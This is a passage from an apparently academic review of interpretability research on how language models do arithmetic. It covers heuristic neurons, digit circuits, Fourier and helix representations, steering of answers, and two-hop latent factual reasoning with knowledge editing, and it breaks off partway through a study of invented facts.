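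Nikankin and colleagues distinguish between *direct* and *indirect* heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both numbers and promotes suitable answers, as the range neuron does. An indirect heuristic depends on a feature of one number, such as whether it is below 50, and its value vector often encodes a feature, rather than an answer, for later neurons to use. The bag of heuristics therefore has some internal order, although no fixed sequence of steps leads to the answer.

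### How a neuron gets its label

A program assigns the labels. To test whether a neuron is a range rule for results from 150 to 180, it goes through these steps:

1. List every subtraction of numbers up to 300 that fits the rule. There are 4,216.
2. Rank all the subtractions by how strongly the neuron responds. For a direct heuristic, multiply each response by how much the value vector favours the right answer.
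3. Take the top 4,216 from this ranking.
4. Give the neuron the label if at least 60% of them are also on the first list.

A neuron can get several labels. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons (200 in each of 16 layers) got at least one label.

The threshold of 60% is much stricter for some rules than for others. About 9% of the subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron that responded at random would reach an overlap of about 9% with that rule. But half of all subtractions start with an even number, so the same neuron would reach 50% for the rule "the first number is even", and a slight bias toward even numbers would be enough to get the label. The program also tries many rules, so the figure of 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how many unimportant neurons would also get a label.

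The researchers found the categories by looking at the neurons' response patterns, and they acknowledge that this imposes human concepts on the model. The unlabelled neurons could follow rules that people don't readily recognize.

### Switching the rules off

If the neurons are labeled with the right rules, switching off all the neurons for one rule should mainly affect the problems that fit it. For each rule, the researchers took 100 problems that fit it and 100 that don't, all of which the model had answered correctly, and set the activity of the rule's neurons to zero. Accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on the others.

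The drop would have been far larger in a model that relied on a single rule. The researchers give two reasons why it was moderate: some neurons don't respond to all the problems that fit their label, and other rules still favour the right answer. One would expect this kind of redundancy from a bag of heuristics.

They therefore also chose the neurons separately for each problem. For 226 − 68, they would look up the rules that apply to 226, 68 or the answer, 158, and switch off the neurons that match those rules best. In all four models, this lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons belonging to rules that don't apply.

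This is good evidence that the labels describe something the model uses, because the labels alone predicted which neurons matter for a given problem. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm. A network that worked out each digit of 158 separately would also have neurons that respond to results with a 5 in the tens place, and switching them off would also make the answer wrong. The experiment shows which features of the answer the neurons represent, but not how the network computed them.

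### Wrong answers and training history

Llama3-8B correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications for numbers up to 300. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether it makes mistakes because it has too few rules for some problems or because the rules that apply contribute too little to the correct answer.

The researchers compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. The problems with wrong answers had more associated neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. However, those neurons together contributed slightly less to the logit of the correct answer. They conclude that the rules fail mainly because they promote the correct answer too weakly.

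That conclusion nearly restates the mistake, since a wrong answer always means that some other token had a higher logit than the correct one. Knowing which neurons favoured the model's answer would be more informative. If the model answered 168 for 226 − 68, for instance, one could check whether the neurons for the tens digit had failed while those for the range and the last digit had worked.

The researchers also asked whether the heuristics replaced an earlier method during training. They compared the final Pythia-6.9B model with copies saved every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 onward. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that would keep their role until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of heuristic neurons at that stage. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy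 close to zero at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues say this makes a separate, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

That may well be true for Pythia, but Pythia is poorly suited to this question. Even after full training, it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It gets 75% of divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0 because the researchers dropped the fractional part. Its training history therefore can't show whether a model better at arithmetic would have moved from heuristics to a general procedure.

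The choice of problems makes this worse, because the researchers looked for the circuits using only problems that the model answers correctly. This excludes few of Llama3-8B's subtractions, but it leaves only one in 25 of Pythia's, and Pythia might process those differently from the rest.

### Heuristics as parts of a digit calculation

A neuron can easily detect whether a result falls in a rough range. If its input encodes the approximate sizes of 226 and 68, it can subtract one from the other and respond when the difference is large enough. But for a neuron to respond whenever the result ends in 8, some earlier computation must already have combined the last digits of the two numbers.

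Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that many of the heuristic neurons belong to separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. They looked for neurons that respond alike to problems with the same digits in one place. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both have 7 + 1 in the units. Then they moved the activity of these neurons from one problem to another:

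- The original problem is 347 + 231 = 578.
- The other problem is 261 + 512 = 773.
- If the units neurons control only the units, copying their activity from the other problem should change the answer from 578 to 573.

In Llama3-8B, this changed the model's answer to the predicted mixture in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The effect was weaker in Llama3-70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama3-8B belonged to one of these groups, whereas 1.5% per layer had been enough for high faithfulness in the earlier study. Groups this large may include many neurons that respond to a digit but do little to calculate it.

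Baeumel and colleagues examined the strongest neurons in each group and found the familiar heuristics, generally in the group for the matching digit. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group, and one for even results was in the units group. They suggest that such heuristics may be parts of the digit circuits rather than an alternative to them. This is plausible but not established, because they looked at only the top 20 neurons per group in each layer.

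If this is right, the distinction between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm becomes less clear. There are only 100 ways to add two digits. A set of rules that covers all 100 in every column gives the right answer to every addition without carries, so it would be an algorithm for those problems even if each neuron implements a simple rule and the columns run in parallel.

Baeumel and colleagues left carries out of their main experiments but tested them separately by copying the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. If the units neurons also passed on the carry, the result should be 582. The model shifted mainly towards 572, so the units digit changed but the tens digit did not. Some other part of the network, which the researchers did not identify, must handle carries. Until that part is found, nobody can say whether Llama3-8B solves 226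 − 68, which needs two borrows, by anything like the column method.

The same study also tested Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their result might not hold for such models, since the column method depends on separating the digits. For 347 + 231, Gemma only has to produce the 5 before running again for the 7. Just before it wrote the first digit, most of its later MLP neurons responded to the hundreds. A group for the tens was large for a few layers and then shrank, and there was no group for the units. The tens group may check for a carry into the hundreds. Gemma therefore seems to calculate about one digit beyond the one it is about to write. This is closer to working in steps than anything Llama3 can do in a single pass, though Gemma starts at the opposite end from the column method.

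### Steering the answer

Disrupting a language model's arithmetic is easier than making it give a chosen answer. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama3-8B give a particular wrong answer. They first picked the 320 neurons that matter most for addition. Switching these off reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while switching off 320 random neurons had no effect.

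To change the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they set the 50 neurons most important for a final 6 to zero, then set the 50 most important for a final 7 to their average activity on sums that end in 7. Such edits worked for 81.4% of sums when they targeted the units digit and 68.1% when they targeted the tens. For the hundreds digit, they worked only 39.0% of the time, even with 100 neurons. The success rate for the units digit was about 49% in the smaller Llama3.2-3B and about 42% in the larger Llama3-70B.

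Success also depended on which digits were involved. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. If the model used ten independent rules, one for each digit, we would not expect closer digits to be easier to swap. Du and colleagues suspect that this pattern is related to how models represent numbers on a helix.

The edit also fixed 213 of 388 sums with a wrong last digit. An experimenter has to know the right digit to do this, so it isn't a way to improve the model. But the result suggests that these mistakes often come from the wrong pattern of activity in neurons that can produce the right answer. This fits the earlier finding that the model doesn't lack rules for the problems it gets wrong.

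Du and colleagues also tried the labelling program on their 320 neurons, using only rules for the digits of the result. It labelled 66 of them. This doesn't contradict the earlier 91%, which also included rules about operands, ranges and remainders. However, a simple linear classifier that used the activity of all 320 neurons identified each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy. Much of the information about a digit is therefore spread over neurons that don't individually follow a clear rule for it, so saying that each neuron implements one heuristic is at best a simplification.

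### The same neurons in code and word problems

All of these experiments used bare arithmetic problems. If the heuristics were tied to that format, the model would need another set for word problems such as "Tom has 226 apples and gives away 68". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare problems, Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models. Accuracy varied considerably with format. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of multiplications right when they were written as bare problems, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems.

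The researchers listed the most important neurons for each of the three formats and selected those that appeared in all three lists. Relative to the size of the lists, the overlap was greatest when each contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are the most likely to be shared. Switching off the shared neurons sharply reduced the signal for the correct answer, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the signal if the lists were long enough. Attention and the earlier layers were left intact in all these tests.

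They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. For multiplication, copying the shared neurons corrected 80–85%. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that a model usually fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit.

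The 97% is not very surprising, because the successful run had already solved the same problem and the important neurons carry the answer by these layers. Copying them may do little more than insert "158" into the failed run, which would work just as well if that run had extracted the wrong numbers from the word problem. The experiment shows that the formats share the last stage of the calculation, but it doesn't locate the cause of the failure, which could lie in the earlier layers or the attention heads.

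A neuron's role seems broadly similar across formats but not identical. On average, 30.6% of the labelled shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, ranging from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. This is far more than chance, which would give about 5% for addition. Many neurons have several labels and kept some of them, so the average overlap between the labels in two formats was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

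Reuse of the same neurons is evidence against one version of the bag account, in which the model has stored responses to strings such as "226 − 68 =". The earlier layers must convert a story, a line of code or a bare sum into a form similar enough for the same neurons to use. This is compositional in a limited sense, because the model first extracts two numbers and an operation, then applies a calculation that doesn't depend on the wording. The sharing appears to be specific to arithmetic. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that the circuits for arithmetic and for language tasks were largely separate in five models.

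However, we can infer little from this reuse about how the neurons calculate the answer. A printed subtraction table would also give the same answer whether the question came from a story or a line of code. The shared neurons could work like such a table, like a collection of overlapping rules, or like digit-by-digit calculation with carries.

The labels in Naganna and colleagues' data are more relevant to this question than the reuse. For bare additions in Llama-3-8B, almost four fifths of the labels on the shared neurons describe the result, such as its range, remainder or digits, and about a fifth describe the numbers being added. Most of these neurons therefore respond to properties of the sum. They could be the final step of a more orderly computation that has already combined the two numbers. Testing this requires knowing how the network represents the numbers before these neurons respond.

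## Fourier and helix accounts of addition

Several studies suggest that language models represent a number partly as a position on a circle, or on several circles at once. Adding two numbers can then be a matter of adding two angles. Suppose that the digits 0 to 9 sit evenly round a circle, 36° apart, with 0 at 0°. The sum 7 + 8 then goes like this:

1. The 7 is at 7 × 36° = 252° and the 8 is at 8 × 36° = 288°.
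2. Together they make 540°.
3. A full turn of 360° changes nothing, so this is the same place as 180°, where the 5 is.

So 7 + 8 ends in 5. The full turn corresponds to the ten that a pupil would carry, and the circle simply loses it. This circle has a *period* of 10, which means that positions repeat every ten numbers and 7, 17 and 27 share a place. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the coordinates

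$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

Researchers call such coordinates *Fourier features*, after the mathematician Joseph Fourier, who built complicated functions out of simple waves.

### Several circles at once

A circle with period 10 can't distinguish 15 from 25. A circle with period 100 can, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 15 into 14 or 16. Using several circles avoids both problems. Suppose that a model compares each possible answer $c$ with the sum $s$ on every circle and adds up how well they match:

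$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_T \cos\frac{2\pi (s - c)}{T}$$

For 7 + 8 and periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, some of the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The correct answer, 15, scores much higher than 14 but only slightly higher than 25, because only the largest circle separates 15 from 25. A model that adds this way should therefore be wrong by ten much more often than by one. It also needs some other measure of size for larger sums, since 115 would score the same as 15.

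*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares adding on circles to using a slide rule, which gives an answer without splitting numbers into digits or carrying. Adding on circles can still be an algorithm, because it gives the right answer for every sum in its range if the angles are accurate enough.

### A network that learned to add on circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of a network learning such an algorithm. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorized these but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the others right.

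By then the network placed every number on five circles. On one of them, each number is 14 places further round than the one before, and on the others the steps are 35, 41, 42 and 52 places. The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it can't add the angles directly. Instead it uses identities from trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and then favours the answer that best matches the result on all five circles, much as in the table above.

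Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. A formula with just five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with the formula slightly raised the probability given to the right answers. Ablating the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved performance. These results are much stronger evidence than a high test score, because the formula describes the whole computation and still works when substituted for the network's logits.

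The circles also formed gradually, while the network was still relying on memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped only later, when training removed the memorized answers. However, addition modulo 113 suits circles unusually well, because its numbers wrap around to 0 after 112.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can learn a different procedure. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes transformers trained on addition modulo 59. It calls the method of adding angles the *Clock* and the alternative the *Pizza*, in which the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle, a point that lies inside the circle.

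On the circle with period 10, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 270° and the midpoint of 1 and 4 in the direction of 90°. Both sums end in 5, and the two midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Each last digit has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. This avoids multiplying coordinates, which the Clock requires and a simple MLP does not do easily.

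The Pizza works poorly when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 5 and the midpoint of 1 and 6 are both the centre, although the sums are 5 and 7. The confidence of a network using the Pizza should therefore depend on the difference between the two numbers, unlike that of a network using the Clock. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform, but not in one with ordinary attention. For single circles in the uniform-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

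The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one of its circles, more than 90% with three, and 100% when complete. A single circle is only a heuristic, but different circles are weak on different sums. A set of heuristics can thus together form an algorithm for the task.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Zhong and colleagues saw lines and more complicated curves in some of the rest but left those networks' methods for later study.

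Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) relates both to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders together determine a number. For example, a number that is odd and divisible by 5 must end in 5. The modulus, 59, is prime and has no smaller divisors to use in this way, so the networks use approximate ones. One group of neurons in a Pizza network responds to numbers about 3.93 apart, so it roughly detects a particular remainder after division by 4.

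Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the inputs to neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as the midpoint method predicts. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. However, the disc describes only the neurons' inputs, and much of the original evidence for two methods came from the outputs, so the networks may still differ in later steps.

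### Circles in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found circles in pretrained models that do ordinary addition. There is less reason to expect circles there, because ordinary addition doesn't start again from 0 and the models learn it from text. They report that MLP layers mainly use features with long periods to estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly use features with short periods to work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Their main model was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition. According to *Close enough?* (2026), they also studied GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning and extended the analysis to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

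The same year, Levy and Geva argued in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent numbers digit by digit. For the last digit, this is hard to distinguish from a circle with period 10. The accounts differ more for the tens digit, because 49 and 50 are neighbours on a circle with period 100 but share no digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe Levy and Geva's causal evidence as limited.

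Periodic patterns in a model do not prove that the model uses them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including simple word embeddings from before the transformer era. The same periods appear even in how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers so often. The period-10 pattern was stronger in an LSTM than in a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could usually recover the last digit from the transformer and could not recover it from the LSTM. A pattern can therefore be present in a form that later layers could not easily use.

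### The helix and its causal tests

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and tested whether models use the circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe each number by its position on a straight line and on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which larger numbers sit higher.

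To test this description, they used activation patching in GPT-J. For example, they could copy the vector for 36 from a run on 36 + 59 into a run on 12 + 59. Over 100 such pairs, copying the whole vector raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 8.3 points on average in the best layer. Copying only the part that the helix describes, which takes nine numbers, raised it by 7.2 points, or 86% as much. Copying the nine directions that capture the most variation raised it by 6.1 points, and using a helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no effect.

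The circles seem to matter because a line alone is too imprecise. One straight line fitted GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly, but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. The helix is still an incomplete description of numbers, since it did worse than the nine general directions on division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

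Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation in GPT-J:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits.

The researchers also described the input to each of the most important neurons with a formula made of waves with the four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas and averaged out every other neuron, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. This is weaker support for the Clock than it may seem, because each formula has 27 adjustable parameters and some of its terms depend directly on the sum. A formula can therefore describe a neuron that responds to the sum without explaining how the network computed it.

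Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, but the midpoint method or a large set of learned rules could also produce the same result from the same inputs. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum explained less than in the other two models, and they think this model likely uses modified or additional methods.

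GPT-J's mistakes fit the circles well. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28%. A forgotten carry would also make an answer ten too low, but these errors were not significantly more common in sums that involve a carry. However, a bag of heuristics whose range rules are too coarse would make the same mistake, as with 47 + 38.

### Months, hours and 28 neurons

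A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), connects the circles to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could have moved six places round it.

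To show this, the researchers copied part of the model's activity from month questions into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted number, such as 14, or a number exactly 100 higher, such as 114. It never named a month. Even when the model had given the wrong month for "twenty months after October", the same experiment often produced the correct sum, 30. This is good evidence of compositional reasoning in a single forward pass, because 14 is an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

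Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP reduced accuracy only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group contributes to the model's representation on a circle with the same period.

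These neurons can look like heuristics individually, but they work together to find the remainder of the sum. For questions about time, one neuron multiplies a signal that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by another that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron's fixed vector is also an arrow on the circle with period 5. Each neuron in the group contributes such an arrow, scaled by its activation, and the combined arrows point to the sum's position on the circle.

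Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours by moving the sum to a different position on circles they had found using ordinary addition. They had to multiply the change by ten, which suggests that other signals also influence the answer. They studied only one model and only questions that involve addition, and did not work out how the model turns the sum 14 into February.

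### Tracing 36 + 59

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They broke the model's activity into *features*, recurring patterns that each respond to something recognizable, and followed how the features affect one another. They found that one path estimates the size of the answer while a parallel path works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path puts the answer between 88 and 97, for example, the last digit of 5 narrows it to 95.

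The model doesn't need a separate carry here, because its estimate of the sum's size already includes it. This works only if the estimate is within about five of the true sum. For very long numbers, an estimate would rarely be that precise, so a model needs some way to carry. *Close enough?* cites work by Wen and colleagues on ten-digit sums, where answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal past the boundary between two digits.

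Some of the features worked like entries in a lookup table. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Claude's explanation of how it found the answer is poor evidence of its method. When asked, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, probably because that is how people explain addition in the text it learned from.

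The two paths resemble both the division of labour that Zhou and colleagues describe and the combination of range and last-digit rules in a bag of heuristics. Lookup features seem to favour the bag of heuristics. But methods that describe activity as separate features may split a smooth circle into pieces, making one continuous calculation look like many entries in a lookup table.

### Rules or slices of a circle

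Heuristic neurons could be responding to the same circles. Suppose a neuron's input follows the circle with period 10 and peaks at 1 for sums that end in 5. The input is 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6, and lower for all others. If the neuron responds only to inputs above 0.9, it acts as a heuristic that detects sums ending in 5.

A range rule can arise in the same way. On the circle with period 100, a neuron that peaks at 165 and responds to inputs above 0.58 is active for every result from 150 to 180. It would also be active from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, unless it also receives information about the overall size from something like the line in the helix. Nikankin and colleagues' method for labeling neurons could make such waves look more like rules than they are, because it uses only the problems to which a neuron responds most strongly. They regard Fourier features as only one part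 of a more complex mechanism.

The two accounts make some different predictions. A neuron that reads a circle should respond weakly to sums just outside its range and often respond again one period away, which would not be expected of an independent range rule. The answers of 114 instead of 14 fit the circle account in this respect, although a model that stores the units and tens as separate digits could make the same mistake.

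A general calculation should also work for pairs of numbers that never appeared together in training, whereas separately learned rules should work only for the combinations they cover. Nanda and colleagues' network passed this test on the 70% of sums left out of its training. The test is hard to run on a pretrained model because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and most of them probably appear somewhere in its training text.

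The patching tests in GPT-J and Llama used the positions of whole numbers, which a sufficiently complete set of rules would handle as well as a rotation would. A more decisive experiment would move one of the numbers to a position between two whole numbers. In 36 + 59, the experimenter could shift the 36 half a step towards 37 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, before the attention heads copy it, and leave its size unchanged. If the model adds angles, the sum should also move by half a step, making 95 and 96 about equally likely, and the shift should have the same effect whatever the second number is. If the model relies on separate rules for particular digits, the answer should switch from 95 to 96 at some threshold as the shift grows, and that threshold should vary with the second number.

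## Skipping the middle step in two-step factual questions

When Llama-3.1-8B worked out which month comes six months after August, it computed 14 as an intermediate step, a number it could not have copied from the question. Factual questions are harder to interpret because a model's training text may already link the start of the question to its answer.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The *subject* of the question is the song. One fact leads from the song to John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, and a second leads from Lennon to the answer, Yoko Ono. The question never names Lennon, so a model that reasons compositionally has to recall him. It can do so in a written chain of thought. If it has to answer immediately, any recall must happen inside the network, which researchers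 call *latent* reasoning.

The model may be able to answer without first identifying Lennon. Many articles mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, and a model trained on them could store a direct link from the song to Ono. This shortcut gives the right answer as long as both facts stay the same.

### Links learned from co-occurrence

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J and three smaller models on single facts, such as who owns Bell Labs. They counted how many documents in the models' training data mention the subject together with each possible answer. Bell Labs appears with its owner, Nokia, in 1,744 documents and with Google in 5,167, and GPT-J answered Google. A rule that always picks the candidate most often mentioned with the subject got about 60% of the facts right when it could choose only among answers of the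 right kind, and GPT-J did no better.

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model's answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because when the right answer rarely appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer will appear with it more often. The models were also more accurate on facts whose subject and answer often appear together. They may have relied on a crude association, but documents that mention both Nokia and Bell Labs often state that Nokia owns Bell Labs, so the models also had more chances to learn the fact itself.

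These were one-step questions, so they can't show that a model skips a middle step. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, studied 3,000 questions with two to four steps. For more than two thirds of them, the subject and the final answer appear together in Wikipedia. One question is where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters. The answer is Atlanta, and Fanta and Atlanta appear together 25,834 times.

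Ju and colleagues then compared the neurons that matter for a whole question with those that matter for its separate steps. In GPT-J, the overlap was 2.9% when the subject and answer often appear together and 3.4% when they rarely do. With a chain of thought, the figures were 3.5% and 3.6%, respectively. These differences are in the direction we would expect if the model linked the subject directly to the answer, but they are too small to be strong evidence.

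### What an edit leaves behind

*Knowledge editing* changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular factual question. Suppose that an editor makes a model believe that Elton John performed "Imagine". The answers should then depend on the route the model takes:

| Question after the edit | Model that recalls the performer | Model with a direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Who performed "Imagine"? | Elton John | Elton John |
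| Who is Elton John's spouse? | David Furnish | David Furnish |
| Who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine"? | David Furnish | Yoko Ono |

The edit changed the link from the song to its performer but did not change the link from the song to Ono. The second model's answers are therefore inconsistent, even though each of its single facts agrees with the edit.

Ju and colleagues edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with three methods and asked three versions of each question. In 15–24% of all cases, the model gave the old answer at least once even though it answered all the single-step questions correctly. Among cases where all the single facts had changed, the share was roughly 24–37%. The subject and answer appeared together more often in cases where the model gave the old answer all three times, which supports the idea of direct links between the two.

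An edited model could also give the old answer without using a direct link. Editing methods change particular layers, and a model may retrieve the second fact in a later layer when it has to work out the bridge first. If the edit had changed Lennon's spouse instead of the song's performer, the model might take both steps and still retrieve the old spouse from a layer that the edit didn't change.

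For questions whose subject and answer appear together more than ten times, the researchers also switched off neurons that contributed to the old answers. In LLaMA-2, this reduced old answers from 29–32% of cases to 21–25%. But the share of cases with at least one correct answer rose by less than 3 percentage points with two of the editing methods and fell slightly with the third. Removing the shortcut did little to help the model combine the edited facts correctly.

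### Looking for the bridge inside the model

A model that takes both steps should represent John Lennon at some point before it answers. Two methods can check for this representation. The *logit lens* converts a vector from a middle layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. *Patchscopes* copies the vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe its content. If Lennon appears in the middle layers and Ono only later, the model probably took two steps.

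In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) decoded internal vectors and found that the model sometimes computed the intermediate answer and sometimes reached the final answer directly, with no detectable trace of the middle step. The direct route was most common when a similar shift in the model's vector space led from each subject to its answer. For example, one fixed vector might lead from any city to the currency used there. Such a shift could work even for a city and currency that never appeared together in training, so a model that takes the direct route has not necessarily memorized the pair.

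Finding a representation of the bridge entity in a model doesn't prove that the model used it to answer the question. The word "Imagine" may activate a representation of Lennon regardless of the question, while the answer comes from a direct link between the song and Ono. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues therefore tested the two steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether mentioning this song made the model recall Stevie Wonder more strongly than mentioning something unrelated to him. They then checked whether strengthening that recall made the model rely more on its stored information about his mother.

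On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at recalling the bridge but not at using it. Results varied widely by question type, and for some types there was evidence of both steps in more than 80% of prompts.

A model may recall the bridge too late to use it. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Biran and others in which models identified the bridge only in late layers, after the layers that could have supplied the second fact. Copying the late vector back into an earlier layer, which gave the model another chance to look up that fact, corrected some of the errors. In other cases the bridge is so prominent that it outweighs the answer, and the model would reply with the bridge itself, "John Lennon".

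### Questions without a direct link

Later in 2024, the same five researchers who studied "Superstition" built a test set meant to exclude shortcuts. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and the country must appear together in many texts, and a model could easily answer correctly without recalling the year.

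The researchers removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. They also removed questions that a model could guess because the answer is very common or part of the question gives it away. To separate failures of reasoning from missing knowledge, they measured how often models that had learned both facts answered the two-step question correctly.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge. Without written steps, the best models were right about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. This may be because ordinary text states many more facts about countries than about particular years, which gives models more training examples of going from a country to something else. Models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, so they could often combine facts in writing that they failed to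 combine internally.

Using Patchscopes, the researchers found the bridge more often in the types of question that models answered well. Pan and colleagues describe this as a difference between genuine reasoning and shortcuts. But the comparison was between bridges that are countries and bridges that are years, so it shows that models form some kinds of bridge more readily than others, not that the bridge is missing when a model uses a shortcut.

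Pan and colleagues estimate that overall performance drops by nearly a factor of three once direct shortcuts are removed, but this figure is rough. Most companies keep their training data private, so some questions with direct links probably remained in the test. On the other hand, the filter removes famous pairs like "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, and models may combine the remaining facts less reliably because they learned them less well.

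### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 fictional couples and birthplaces. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included two-step questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They tested the models on the other 243 couples.

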